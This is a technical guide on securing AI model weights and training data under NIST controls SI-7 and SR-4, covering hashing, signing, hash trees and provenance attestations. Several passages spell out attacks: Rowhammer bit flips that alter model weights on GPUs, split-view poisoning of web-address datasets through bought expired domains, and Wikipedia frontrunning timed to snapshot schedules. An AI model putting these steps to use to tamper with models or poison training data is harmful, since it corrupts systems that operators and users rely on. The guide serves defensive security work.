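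SI-7(12) is the enhancement closest to a load-time check, since it requires an organisation to verify software before running it. But NIST limits it to user-installed software and includes it in no baseline. The programme can use SI-7(1) instead, though it should specify a check "each time a server loads the model" and not just "at startup". NIST's examples refer to system startup and restart, and a server can load new weights without restarting.

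### Between the check and the load

Checking a file and then loading it usually means reading it twice. Suppose a tool hashes the model from 09:00:00 to 09:00:20, and the server starts loading it at 09:00:25. An intruder who can write to the directory has at least five seconds to swap a weight file, and longer for the files the tool read first. The intruder can also make the next check pass by restoring the original after the server has loaded the replacement. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

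The simplest remedy is for the programme to copy the model to a read-only snapshot, verify the snapshot and load the model from it. An intruder would then need control of the storage system itself to change the files after the check.

Loading software can also close the gap by reading each file once and hashing the same bytes it loads. It should not serve requests until every digest has matched. Widely used loading libraries do not do this by default, so the programme's engineers would have to add it.

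A third method uses fs-verity, a Linux feature that makes a file read-only, divides it into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each block. It then hashes those digests in groups of 128, and repeats this until one digest remains. When a program reads a block from the disk, Linux checks it against this tree of digests and returns an error if it doesn't match. For a 140 GB file, the tree takes about 1.1 GB. The tree's top digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the programme has to record and protect it separately.

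These protections need to stay in place after loading if the software uses memory mapping, in which the operating system reads parts of the weight file from disk only as the model uses them. A change to the file can therefore affect a running model, even if the file was correct when the server started.

### Changes in memory

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The loading software copies the weights there, often in a different arrangement or at a different precision, so the file's digest no longer applies. SI-16, the memory protection control, is in the moderate and high baselines, but it covers only unauthorised code execution. It doesn't cover changes to weights in memory, because changing a weight doesn't run any code.

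Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated such a change in *GPUHammer* (2025) using Rowhammer, an attack that reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacking program shared a GPU with the victim's model but had no permission to write to the model's memory. The researchers produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. In the image-recognition models they tested, a single flip cut accuracy from about 80% to 0.1% in the worst case.

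Flipping one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which far outweighs the other values in the calculation.

The attack worked with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit. Enabling it on the A6000 slowed machine-learning workloads by up to 10% and reduced usable memory by about 6%. The researchers saw no flips on the two other GPUs they tested, an A100 and an RTX 3080, but this does not prove that they are immune.

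*GPUBreach* (2026), from the same university, extended the method to the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can use. Flipping bits there let the attacking program read and write other programs' memory. An attacker with that access could choose new values for the weights instead of relying on where a flip happens to land, and might alter a few answers without making the model visibly fail.

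Both attacks require the attacker to run code on the same GPU, so the risk is greater on a shared cloud server than on the programme's isolated network, where the maintenance model can run on dedicated GPUs. ECC is worthwhile in either case because memory errors also happen by accident.

The programme can test a running model by regularly asking it a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with recorded ones. This would reveal damage as severe as that in the GPUHammer experiment but could easily miss a small, targeted change. Reloading the model from verified files every night would remove both kinds of change. SI-14, which covers regularly refreshing components from a known state, supports this practice. Its first enhancement lists write-once and offline storage as trusted sources, but no baseline includes SI-14 or the enhancement.

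### What to do when a check fails

SI-7(5), which is only in the high baseline, requires an automatic response to integrity violations. The organisation can choose to shut the system down, restart it or apply other controls. NIST's discussion gives reversing the change and triggering an alert as examples, so an organisation can meet the requirement without taking the model out of service.

A restart is risky on its own, because the server may load the same altered file again. The main alternatives suit different circumstances:

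| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and work without the model | Wrong answers would do more harm than delay | An attacker can disable the model by changing one byte |
| Load an earlier version | The programme has a verified copy whose known flaws are tolerable | An attacker can force the programme back to a weaker model |
| Alert and continue | Only the stored file has changed, and the running copy passed its check at loading | Nobody acts on the alert, and the next restart loads the altered file |

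Before using any of these, the server should check a second copy of the current version, kept on separate storage. If that copy matches the reference digest, the crews can keep using the same model, and the attacker has gained little.

If the second copy also fails, the maintenance programme could load the previous version. CM-2(3), in the moderate and high baselines, requires organisations to keep earlier configurations so that they can roll back. The server must check the older files against their own reference digest, and somebody should confirm beforehand that the programme didn't replace that version because of a serious flaw. If no verified version remains, the crews can search the repair manuals by hand. NIST lists fallback to a manual mode among the actions a CP-2 contingency plan can include.

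If a model helps a ship's crew identify incoming missiles, shutting it down during an attack could be worse than continuing to use a model whose integrity is in doubt. The crew might reasonably keep using a copy that passed its check at loading, with a clear warning on the screen, until they can switch safely. NIST advises organisations to consider whether automatic shutdown conflicts with the need for continuity during an incident. The mission owner should decide in advance whether the system may keep running after an alert, and for how long, because an operator would struggle to make that decision well under pressure.

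Whatever the response, staff should copy the altered files before restoring the good ones. Investigators will need the copies to find out what changed and whether the same person altered anything else. The check will also fail if engineers update the model but forget to update its reference digest, and staff who often see these harmless failures will start ignoring real alarms. Engineers should update the model and its digest in the same approved change.

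### What an assessor examines

Assessors use SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), which sets out how to assess each control. For SI-7, it splits the blank in part a into software, firmware and information, and does the same for the actions in part b. The assessor checks whether the organisation has defined each one, and can therefore see whether and where the owner has listed the weights.

The assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the tools:

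| Method | Evidence for SI-7 | What this means for the maintenance model |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Integrity policy and procedures, security plan, design documents, configuration settings, tool documentation, records from the tools and audit records | The filled-in control, the reference digests and hashing settings, the list of excluded files, and logs of passed and failed checks |
| Interview | People responsible for integrity and security, and system administrators | The engineer who approves new digests, and the person who receives alerts |
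| Test | The integrity verification tools | A check of the production files, and trials with altered copies |

Logs of passed checks are weak evidence, because a broken tool could produce them too. The assessor should ask the team to change one byte of a weight file in one test copy of the model, delete a file from a second copy and add a file to a third. Each change should make verification fail, stop the server from loading the model and produce an alert. This test would have exposed the false passes in version 1.0 of the OMS tool.

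The assessor should also recompute the root digest with a separate installation of the tool, because the programme's own verification software cannot be trusted if an intruder has replaced it. For the same reason, the example entry for SI-7a includes the loading software and the reference record as well as the weights.

SI-7 depends on other controls, such as those limiting who can change the files. SP 800-53B encourages organisations to group controls with a common purpose into a capability. The failure of one control may or may not defeat the capability. A missed daily check is less serious if the model is on read-only storage and every server verifies it when loading. If the same administrator can change both the weights and the reference digest, altered weights can pass every check.

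### How much signing and checking takes place

Few model publishers sign their models in a way that users can easily check. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but customers have to verify the signatures themselves. Google's engineers have worked on a prototype for Kaggle, the company's platform for sharing models and datasets.

Developers can sign their Git commits on Hugging Face, and the site marks commits with valid signatures as verified. They can also upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file. Hugging Face requires neither. Its download software includes a command that compares downloaded files with the checksums on the site, but the user has to run it. The comparison can catch a damaged download, but not files that an intruder has changed on Hugging Face itself.

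*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found that nearly all packages were signed on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, while signatures were rare on Hugging Face. The survey predates OMS, so it doesn't measure adoption of that format.

The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many users check them. Linux distributions come closest to universal checking, because their package managers, such as apt and dnf, normally accept only packages signed with the distribution's key. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, has an older signing system. As Nesbitt reports, its installer checks those signatures only when the user specifies a trust policy, and the registry's own guide describes the system as rarely used.

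Like the RubyGems installer and unlike apt, model-loading libraries do not check signatures by default, so an engineer can load a model with an invalid OMS signature and never find out. The maintenance programme has to verify signatures in its own deployment process and stop the deployment when verification fails.

Signed records can help investigators even when nobody checked them at installation. In the Ultralytics attack, the first malicious releases had valid attestations because they came through the project's own workflow. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen access token, and those had no attestations. According to Nesbitt, this difference let investigators separate the two groups.

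## Datasets: frozen copies and lists of web addresses

The example SI-7 entry for the maintenance model covers the frozen training snapshot as well as the weights. The programme can hash that snapshot like any other set of files, and an OMS signature can cover it. But people correct and delete individual records in a dataset, so the programme will sometimes need to check a single record. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately.

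### Digests for files, records and trees

The simplest arrangement is to record one digest per file. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) combines 37 public releases of battery measurements and hashes all 7,209 files. Publishers had posted checksums for 5,935 of them, and all of these matched. For the rest, the only digests are the paper's own. With those, a later user can check that a file matches the copy that was hashed, but can't tell whether that copy matches what the publisher released.

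Three of the releases came from a host that builds a new download archive for each request. Archives usually store details such as their creation time, so the digest can change even when the files inside are the same. Hashing the extracted files avoids this problem.

If the programme keeps a million repair log entries in one file, a mismatch in the file's digest shows that something changed but not which entry. The programme can instead hash each entry separately. It then has to use one consistent byte format for entries, including the order of the fields, because the same entry saved in two formats produces different digests.

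| Method, for a million entries in one file | Reference data | What a mismatch reveals | Needed to check one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digest for the file | 32 bytes | Something in the file changed | The whole file |
| One digest per entry | 32 MB | Which entries changed | The entry and the signed list of digests (32 MB) |
| Hash tree | 32 bytes for the root, 64 MB for the whole tree | Which entries changed, if the programme kept the whole tree | The entry and 20 digests (640 bytes) |

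A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the digests of the entries in pairs, layer by layer, until a single root digest remains. The programme signs only the root. Linux's fs-verity uses a similar tree for the blocks of a file.

With eight entries, the programme first computes eight digests, D1 to D8. It hashes them in pairs to get D12, D34, D56 and D78, hashes those in pairs to get D1234 and D5678, and hashes these two to get the root. Suppose a repair later goes wrong, and an investigator asks whether entry 3 was in the snapshot. The programme sends entry 3 and three digests: D4, D12 and D5678. The investigator already has the signed root and does four calculations, where H is the hash function:

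1. D3 = H(leaf ‖ 3 ‖ entry 3)
2. D34 = H(node ‖ D3 ‖ D4)
3. D1234 = H(node ‖ D12 ‖ D34)
4. root = H(node ‖ D1234 ‖ D5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 was in the snapshot in exactly that form. Changing one character of the entry would change D3 and every digest computed from it, including the root. The investigator doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

The words "leaf" and "node" are fixed labels. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, includes them in its definition of a hash tree. Without labels, someone could present the 64 bytes of D1 and D2 as a log entry. Those bytes hash to D12, so D34 and D5678 would complete a valid proof for an entry that never existed.

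Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest to the proof. For a dataset of 400 million records, the proof needs 29 digests, or 928 bytes. The OMS root digest is less convenient for checking a single file, because the software joins all the digests and hashes them together, so the checker needs the complete list. This is not a problem for a model with a few dozen files.

A tree is less useful for proving that an entry is absent. The programme could sort the entries by log number and show that 4711 and 4713 are neighbours, which would leave no place for 4712. The investigator would still have to trust that the programme sorted the whole tree correctly.

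The digests can also leak information. Repair logs are short and repetitive, so someone who receives D4 could hash likely entries until one matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the programme reveals the value only along with the entry.

The programme must also decide what each digest covers. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a tree for sound recordings in which each leaf covers a sample's identifier, its label and the digests of its files. If the leaf covered only the recording, an attacker could relabel a failing pump as healthy without changing the root. In the proposed pipeline, the training software checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root is wrong. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also puts each record's source, licence and preprocessing into the leaf.

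### Pinned versions of a dataset

Dataset tools let engineers request a fixed version, much as they can pin a model. Hugging Face's dataset library accepts a commit identifier along with the dataset's name. DVC, which tracks large data files alongside code, stores a digest of the data in a small text file in the Git repository. It uses MD5 by default, which is vulnerable to collisions, so the programme should add a signed list of SHA-256 digests.

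Some systems make the digest part of the address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a set of photographs for training software to detect dog waste, is available this way through peer-to-peer networks. It also offers ordinary downloads but encourages researchers to cite the content hashes.

If the publisher deletes a pinned dataset, later requests return an error, so the programme should keep its own copy of anything it may need to show an assessor.

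### When the digest doesn't describe the training data

A model's file often records the name and digest of its training dataset. Deletions, corrections and the training software can make this record misleading about what the model learned from.

The law sometimes requires deletions from a dataset. In December 2023 the non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images with captions, after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024 (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). The clean-up removed 2,236 links, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). That is fewer than one entry in two million, but removing them changed the list's digest. Someone with a digest for each entry could show that nothing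 else had changed.

Deletions have to reach derived datasets too. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of 103.8 million images, partly from LAION's older list. It kept only the LAION images that also appear in the re-released safe list, which meant removing 1.29 million images. A team that had pinned the old list would not have received this correction. Someone at the maintenance programme should therefore watch for withdrawals from any public dataset it has pinned.

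A hash tree makes it easier to delete data and still use an old signature. If a mechanic's personal details must be removed from the repair logs, the programme can delete the entry and its random value but keep the leaf digest. Anyone can then still check the remaining entries against the original root. If the whole file had only a single digest, nobody could check what remained of the old snapshot after the deletion.

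A simpler mistake is to replace the digest in an existing model's record after someone corrects the dataset's labels. Suppose a clerk corrects 300 log entries that name the wrong part. The corrected snapshot is better data, but the existing model learned from the old one. The programme should leave the old digest in that model's record and attach the new digest to the next model.

The training software may also change the data after reading it. It might skip entries under 20 words, remove duplicates, shuffle the rest and stop before reaching the end. If the snapshot has 200,000 entries and the model is trained on only 150,000 of them, the snapshot's digest is accurate but identifies a different dataset from the one used in training. Order also matters, because training on the same entries in a different order produces different weights.

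For a dataset the size of the repair logs, the programme can write the filtered and shuffled entries to disk and hash that file as well as the original snapshot. Very large projects without the storage for a second copy can instead record the filtering code, its settings and the random seed. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training performed by an outside provider, fixes a hash-tree root over the ordered records and specifies preprocessing and batch size separately. Either record shows what data somebody prepared, but linking it to a training run takes further evidence, such as the step-by-step commitments in *Training Witnesses* (2026).

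The programme's repair manuals pose another problem because they are PDFs, and the text a PDF shows on screen can differ from the text that software extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found that many extraction tools and language-model services are vulnerable to such files. An engineer could read a manual, approve it and sign its digest while the model learned a different torque setting from the same file. The programme should extract the text first, review that text, and hash both it and the PDF.

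### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Suppose the programme also wants a model that recognises aircraft parts in photographs, and an engineer finds a public dataset of 400 million images with captions. Each row of the download has a web address, a caption and perhaps the image's size, but not the image itself.

Publishers release web addresses instead of the images themselves because the images would fill hundreds of terabytes and copyright or privacy law may forbid redistributing them. CommonPool, a 12.8-billion-image dataset from the DataComp project, is a table of such addresses. Hong and colleagues explain that it comes with a script that fetches each image from its original site, so every user has to scrape the web again.

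If the publisher signs the table, the signature covers the addresses and captions but not the images, which each website's operator controls. An engineer can therefore verify the signature and still download content that the publisher never saw.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, turned this gap into an attack that they call split-view poisoning. It works as follows:

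1. The curator downloads an image, filters out unsuitable material and adds the image's address and caption to the list.
2. The curator publishes the list, with or without a signature.
3. The owner of a website on the list stops paying for its domain name, and the registration lapses.
4. An attacker searches the public list for lapsed domains and buys one.
5. The attacker puts different images at the old addresses.
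6. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's images with the curator's captions.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data, because the replacement images can stay up for as long as the attacker pays for the domain. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack. A website's existing owner, or an intruder on the site, could also replace images without buying a domain.

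### How much of a dataset an attacker could buy

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. The table gives their results for seven of the ten, including the share of each dataset an attacker could buy for $1,000. The last column gives that share as a number of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable |
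|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

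The shares an attacker could buy are minimums, and they range from 0.01% to 0.61% across the ten datasets. The paper also includes a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, but this is left over from the first version, which assumed a budget of $10,000. Older datasets tend to have larger shares on expired domains, but an attacker can buy far more images per dollar in the large recent ones.

The best-known figure is lower still. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In a dataset of 400 million entries, that is 40,000 images, at about 0.15 cents each a year. The researchers used far fewer, 1,000 images, to make a test model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

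New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day in August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

The attack affects only people who download the data after the domain changes owners. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. For CC3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

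The researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their strict counting rules may have missed people who used several machines. The researchers served an error message instead of images, so they poisoned none of the downloads.

They also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one that was suspicious, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. They looked for domains that had changed hands, so they would have missed a site an intruder had taken over.

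### Frontrunning: bad content in the snapshot itself

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, frontrunning, against datasets built from periodic full snapshots, with Wikipedia as the main example. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows when the copying software will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Even after volunteers repair the live article, the bad version stays in the snapshot.

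The copying is easy to predict. English Wikipedia makes snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several processes work through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. An attacker can estimate the time for an article from the previous snapshot:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the software reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after the start last time, it will probably take about as long this time. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. They also allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate, and assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour on average. Roughly a third of reversals take longer than an hour.

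From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They calculated these rates from past edits and did not change any articles. They expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

A digest can't catch frontrunning, because the curator hashes a snapshot that already contains the malicious edit, and every later user's copy matches that digest. In split-view poisoning, the content changes after the curator has looked at it, so a digest taken when the curator looked would expose the change.

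The defences against frontrunning therefore change when articles are copied or released. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would force an attacker to keep a bad edit in place all day. With an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles against an attacker who doesn't keep repeating the edit. Alternatively, the curator can delay a snapshot's release and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, up from 50% with a five-minute delay.

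The maintenance programme's logs are vulnerable to the same attack. If the engineers freeze them at midnight on the first of every month, anyone with permission to edit can insert a false entry at 23:55 and remove it after midnight. The team could freeze the logs at unannounced times, then wait a week and review every entry changed or removed since the freeze before signing the snapshot.

### A digest for every item

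To defend against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose that the curator hash each image when first downloading it and publish the digest beside the address. The user's software then hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. SHA-256 digests for 400 million images take about 13 GB, which is small relative to the dataset. The curator should sign the whole list, including the digests, because an attacker who could edit the digests could make replacement images pass the check.

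The check catches every change, but most changes are harmless. Websites resize pictures, save them again at a different quality or upload sharper versions. The researchers had the original CC3M images from 2018 and compared them with a download from 2023:

| CC3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
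| Online with a matching digest | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A user who rejected every image that didn't match its digest would have lost 62% of the images still online. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced about 2,600 of them, so the check would have rejected nearly 700 images for each one the attacker controlled. That is a large loss for a general image model. A smaller dataset of known images may be the better choice for a model that identifies aircraft parts, and the programme could review the mismatches by hand if there were only a few thousand. Downloading soon after publication also reduces the loss, because CC3M's websites had five years to change their images.

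Perceptual hashes are a more tolerant alternative. Pictures that look similar get similar values, so resizing usually doesn't matter. COYO-700M includes them, and *MerkleSpeech* (2026) applies the idea to sound by signing fingerprints of short stretches of speech instead of the exact file. Perceptual hashes can help find accidental damage or sort harmless changes for review. But an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes shouldn't be the only check on which images enter a sensitive training set.

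### Who publishes digests and who checks them

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with SHA-256 digests of the images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. *DataComp* (2023) lists a SHA-256 field in CommonPool's metadata and describes it as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". Three other large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no such digests.

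A digest protects only against changes made after it was computed. Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so its digests presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the published digest would match the replacement.

Few users seem to check the digests of the files they download. PubFig and FaceScrub already had digests before the research, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that verified them. Most downloads of the larger datasets go through a tool called img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests the researchers logged. They added an option to the tool to verify SHA-256 digests.

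According to its PyPI page, *img2dataset* computes and stores a SHA-256 digest of each original image but by default does not compare it with the published one. The page also notes that some mismatched images "are actually still good". Its example for LAION-5B uses MD5, which protects against someone who buys a domain later and replaces the image, but not against a website owner who prepared two images with the same MD5 hash in advance.

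By default, the tool also resizes images to 256 by 256 pixels and saves them again as JPEGs, so the files on the user's disk don't match the published digests even when the originals did. CommonPool's script also blurs any faces it detects, unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real faces. A programme that uses such a dataset has to make a second manifest for the processed files, because the model learns from those.

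Many entries in such lists can stop working within a few years. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) reports on a list of 8,846 identifiers for street-level photographs, published in January 2024. By August 2026, only 4,526 (51%) still led to an image. This count doesn't show how many of the remaining images have changed.

Dead links also mean that two people can follow the same instructions and end up with different data. *Theia* (2026) aimed to download 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs, replacing each link that failed for good with another from the remaining 1.7 million. Its software also had to reject error pages that some sites returned disguised as images. A repeat a year later would skip different links and choose different replacements. Opt-outs have a similar effect, because img2dataset skips images whose websites have asked AI developers not to use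 them, and more sites may opt out over time.

For the parts-recognition model, the safest course is to download the images once, check them against the published digests, keep a full copy and sign a manifest of it. Every later training run should read from that copy, so that a lapsed domain could no longer change the data. The programme would still have to confirm that the licences allow this and remove any images it is no longer allowed to keep.

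### The AI Data Security guidance

Much of this is now official advice. On 22 May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint information sheet, *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The sheet doesn't add a requirement to SI-7, but a programme could cite it when explaining its choices to an authorising official.

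Its advice on hashing and signing follows the data from arrival to training:

| Stage | Advice | For the maintenance programme |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Check for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign the dataset | Review the logs and extracted manual text before signing |
| In storage and transfer | Use checksums and cryptographic hashes | Verify the snapshot after each move between networks |
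| When somebody changes the data | Have that person sign the revision, and store lasting changes as new entries | The clerk who corrects a part number signs the correction |
| Over the long term | Keep a signed, append-only record of changes | Store it where the people who edit the logs can't alter it |
| Before training | Check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop and audit the data | Make the training software refuse to start |

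The agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures for datasets used in training and fine-tuning. OMS doesn't support these yet, so the programme would need the additional ML-DSA signature made with OpenSSL. The agencies also accept that an append-only record can conflict with the need to delete old material, but they don't explain how to reconcile the two. A hash tree with deletable entries is one way.

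For lists of web addresses, the sheet adopts the defence from Carlini and colleagues. The agencies recommend that curators attach a digest to every item, download the content again from time to time, and remove or flag anything that has changed. They recommend that users discard whatever fails the check. They don't mention how much harmless data this can discard. For CC3M, it was more than half of the images still online. The agencies also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains nothing malicious when they publish it. No curator can inspect billions of images, so such a certificate would mostly describe the filters the curator ran.

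To counter frontrunning, the sheet advises collectors to randomise or lengthen their snapshots, and advises users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. The agencies acknowledge that this depends on reviewers noticing bad edits, and that subtle ones may look valid to a person.

The advice is weakest for raw web crawls, which nobody has curated. NSA and its partners point out that these have no original version to attach a digest to. Outsiders can add text to many of these pages without buying a domain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The agencies suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that can't check such data not to use it. The maintenance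 programme can follow that advice for its own training data, but the developer of its open-weight model probably trained it on web crawls, and the programme may have no digest of that data.

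## Recording origin and changes under SR-4

SR-4 requires the organisation to keep a history of every item it names in the control's blank. For its base model, the programme can record who released the model, which files arrived and what its engineers did with them, but it can't reconstruct the web crawls behind the model. NIST's glossary defines provenance as a chronology, so the order of events matters. The chronology may include the people and processes involved in work on a component.

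*SR-4 Provenance*, the control's catalogue entry, also advises organisations to plan how they will transfer the provenance record when a component changes owner, and how they will prevent unauthorised changes to that record. A shared spreadsheet would be a poor choice because an engineer who swapped the weights could also edit the weights' recorded history.

The control has four enhancements:

| Enhancement | Requirement | For the maintenance model |
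|---|---|---|
| SR-4(1), identity | Identify the organisations, processes and people in the supply chain | The developer's signing identity, the hub account, the training and conversion services, and whoever approved each run |
| SR-4(2), track and trace | Give critical components a unique identifier and follow them through the supply chain | The root digest with its hashing settings, and a list of the machines that hold copies |
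| SR-4(3), genuine and not altered | Validate what arrives, using controls the organisation chooses | A check of the developer's OMS signature on receipt |
| SR-4(4), pedigree | Validate the internal composition and provenance of critical technology | Evidence for the base model, datasets, training code and software libraries |

Unlike the serial numbers and radio tags that NIST gives as examples for SR-4(2), a digest is the same for every copy of a model. If ten servers hold copies, the programme needs a separate list of their locations. Every conversion also produces a new digest, which somebody has to link to the old one. For SR-4(1), the identification must be good enough to support an investigation if, for instance, another company buys a supplier. A hub account can also change owners, so the record should include who controlled it on the day of the download.

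### Which systems start with SR-4

NIST leaves SR-4 and its four enhancements out of all three of its baselines. All three include SR-3 on supply-chain processes, SR-5 on purchasing, SR-10 on inspection and SR-11 on counterfeits. A civilian agency therefore has to manage supply-chain risk, but it could satisfy those controls without keeping a history of any model. Its assessors will have no provenance requirement to test unless the agency adds SR-4.

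For national security systems, CNSS selects SR-4 at every level of confidentiality, integrity and availability, partly because of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who pursue a target over a long period. It selects none of SR-4's four enhancements. It selects SI-7 only where the integrity rating is moderate or high, so the starting controls for a system with a low integrity rating require a record of where its components came from but not a check under SI-7 that they are unchanged.

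The maintenance programme takes its controls from CNSS, so it already has SR-4. CNSS does not specify which items SR-4 must cover, so the programme should list the base model, every later set of weights, the frozen datasets and the training code. It should also add SR-4(3), which adds almost no work because the engineers verify the developer's signature anyway.

### What a signature on the final weights leaves out

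If the programme signs only the finished model, the signature supports SR-4(3) and the root digest supplies the identifier for SR-4(2). But an investigator would learn nothing from either about the base model, training data, code or intermediate conversions.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim links the model to a digest. A provenance claim describes the inputs and process used to produce the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. An ordinary OMS signature provides only an integrity claim.

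CoSAI approved this scheme in September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced its publication that November. At the first of its three maturity levels, organisations sign each model as a sealed package. At the second, they link the signatures of related models, and at the third, they publish structured records that software can check against a policy. Suppliers will be at different levels. If the base model's developer offers only a signature, the programme can keep detailed records of its own work, but those records will begin with a model whose training it can't examine.

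CoSAI also advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. It recommends a second attestation at publication. If the files are meant to be identical, comparing the two root digests would expose a change made in between.

### A chain of attestations

Provenance claims for models can use the same in-toto statement format as OMS, with a different predicate. SLSA's provenance predicate was designed for software builds, but it can also describe fine-tuning, which takes inputs, runs a process and produces files. For a fine-tuning run, the main fields would hold the following.

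| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Root digest of the new weights |
| Build type | An identifier for the programme's fine-tuning procedure |
| External parameters | The choices made by whoever started the run, such as the dataset, learning rate and number of passes |
| Resolved dependencies | Digests of the starting model, dataset, training code and libraries |
| Builder | Identity of the service that ran the training |

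SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted and requires recipients to check them. An engineer could start the approved procedure with an unapproved dataset, and the service would still produce an accurate record with a valid signature. Someone would discover the problem only by comparing the dataset's digest with the approved digest.

Suppose the programme trains its model on the repair manuals, fine-tunes it on the repair logs, and then quantizes it. Each step produces one attestation. The digests below are invented and shortened.

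| Attestation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training on manuals | Base model `5e0b`, manual text `91d7`, training code `c3f2` | Adapted model `a41c` |
| Fine-tuning | Adapted model `a41c`, log snapshot `77e9`, training code `c3f2` | Tuned model `d806` |
| Quantization | Tuned model `d806`, conversion tool `1b5a` | Production model `f92e` |

The output of each step appears among the inputs of the next, so a verifier can work backwards:

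1. Hash the files on the server. The root digest is `f92e`, so the verifier finds the quantization attestation with that subject and checks its signature and signer.
2. Compare the recorded settings with the approved ones, such as 4 bits per weight.
3. Take `d806` from the inputs, find the fine-tuning attestation with that output, and repeat the checks.
4. Do the same for `a41c` and the training on manuals.
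5. Check the original inputs. The base model should have the developer's signature, the two datasets should match their signed manifests, and the code should match an approved version.

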